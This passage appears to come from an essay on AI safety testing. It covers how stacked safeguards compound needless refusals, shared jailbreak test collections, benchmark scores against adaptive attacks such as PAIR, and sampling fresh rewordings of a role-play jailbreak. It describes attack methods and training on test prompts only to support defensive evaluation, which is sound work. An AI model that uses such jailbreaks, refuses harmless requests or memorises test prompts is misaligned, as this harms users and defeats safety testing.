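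Each extra safeguard can also block more harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, which together refused 83% of harmless test requests, rather than the 60% expected from testing each one separately. Many of these requests came from tests designed to reveal needless refusals, so ordinary users would probably see a lower rate. But few companies would accept a rate close to 83%, and most would do better with one or two filters that have different weaknesses.

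*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose, and that none of the objections it considers is decisive against monoculture in general. The invented example supports this to some extent, since fewer attacks work for someone who can try every company when the companies share a filter. But the case for variety is stronger for prompt injection, because a single failure in a shared defence can affect every company's customers at once.

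### Shared tests before release

Companies can also share a test and each choose how to pass it. Suppose Alder adds the play trick to a common collection, with several rewordings and a few harmless requests for scenes from plays. Before Birch releases a model, it runs the whole collection several times. If the play trick works, Birch can fix the model before the public uses it. Birch can also see from the harmless requests whether the model refuses to write any scene.

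This is like a regression test in software, and it has the same limit as the test that missed WebKit's reopened flaw. A model can refuse every request in a collection and still answer a new version of one of them.

*aiXamine* (2026) shows how large the gap can be. It scored models on two kinds of known jailbreak and on PAIR, a method in which another AI model keeps rewriting a request until it works. PAIR has been public since 2023, but it produces new text each time. Higher scores mean more resistance.

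| Model | Known jailbreaks | Encoded requests | PAIR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75.0 | 90.2 |
| Grok 4 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23.0 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20.0 | 70.4 |

All four models would pass if the pass mark were an average of 70, even though Grok 4 and Gemini 3 scored only 23 and 20 against PAIR, an attack that adapts. A separate pass mark for adaptive attacks would prevent a high average from masking such low scores. Testing against these attacks can also show progress, since the older models GPT-4o and Grok 3 scored only 5 and 0 against PAIR.

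Publishing a collection of test prompts lets small companies use it but also lets developers train on the prompts, so MLCommons keeps its collection secret. Ming and colleagues instead published nine test sets for six new threats, because older collections don't cover attacks that appeared later. A sensible compromise would be to publish older prompts and keep recent ones secret until most companies have had time to respond.

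The organisers of a test could also draw new rewordings for each release. Suppose the play trick has thousands of possible rewordings. If Birch has trained on the 20 in the public collection, passing those 20 shows almost nothing about the rest. If the organisers pick 20 at random that Birch has never seen, and all 20 fail, the organisers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the rewordings would work. To lower that figure to 1%, about 300 rewordings would all have to fail. The result applies only to the play trick, and a jailbreak of another kind would need its own test.
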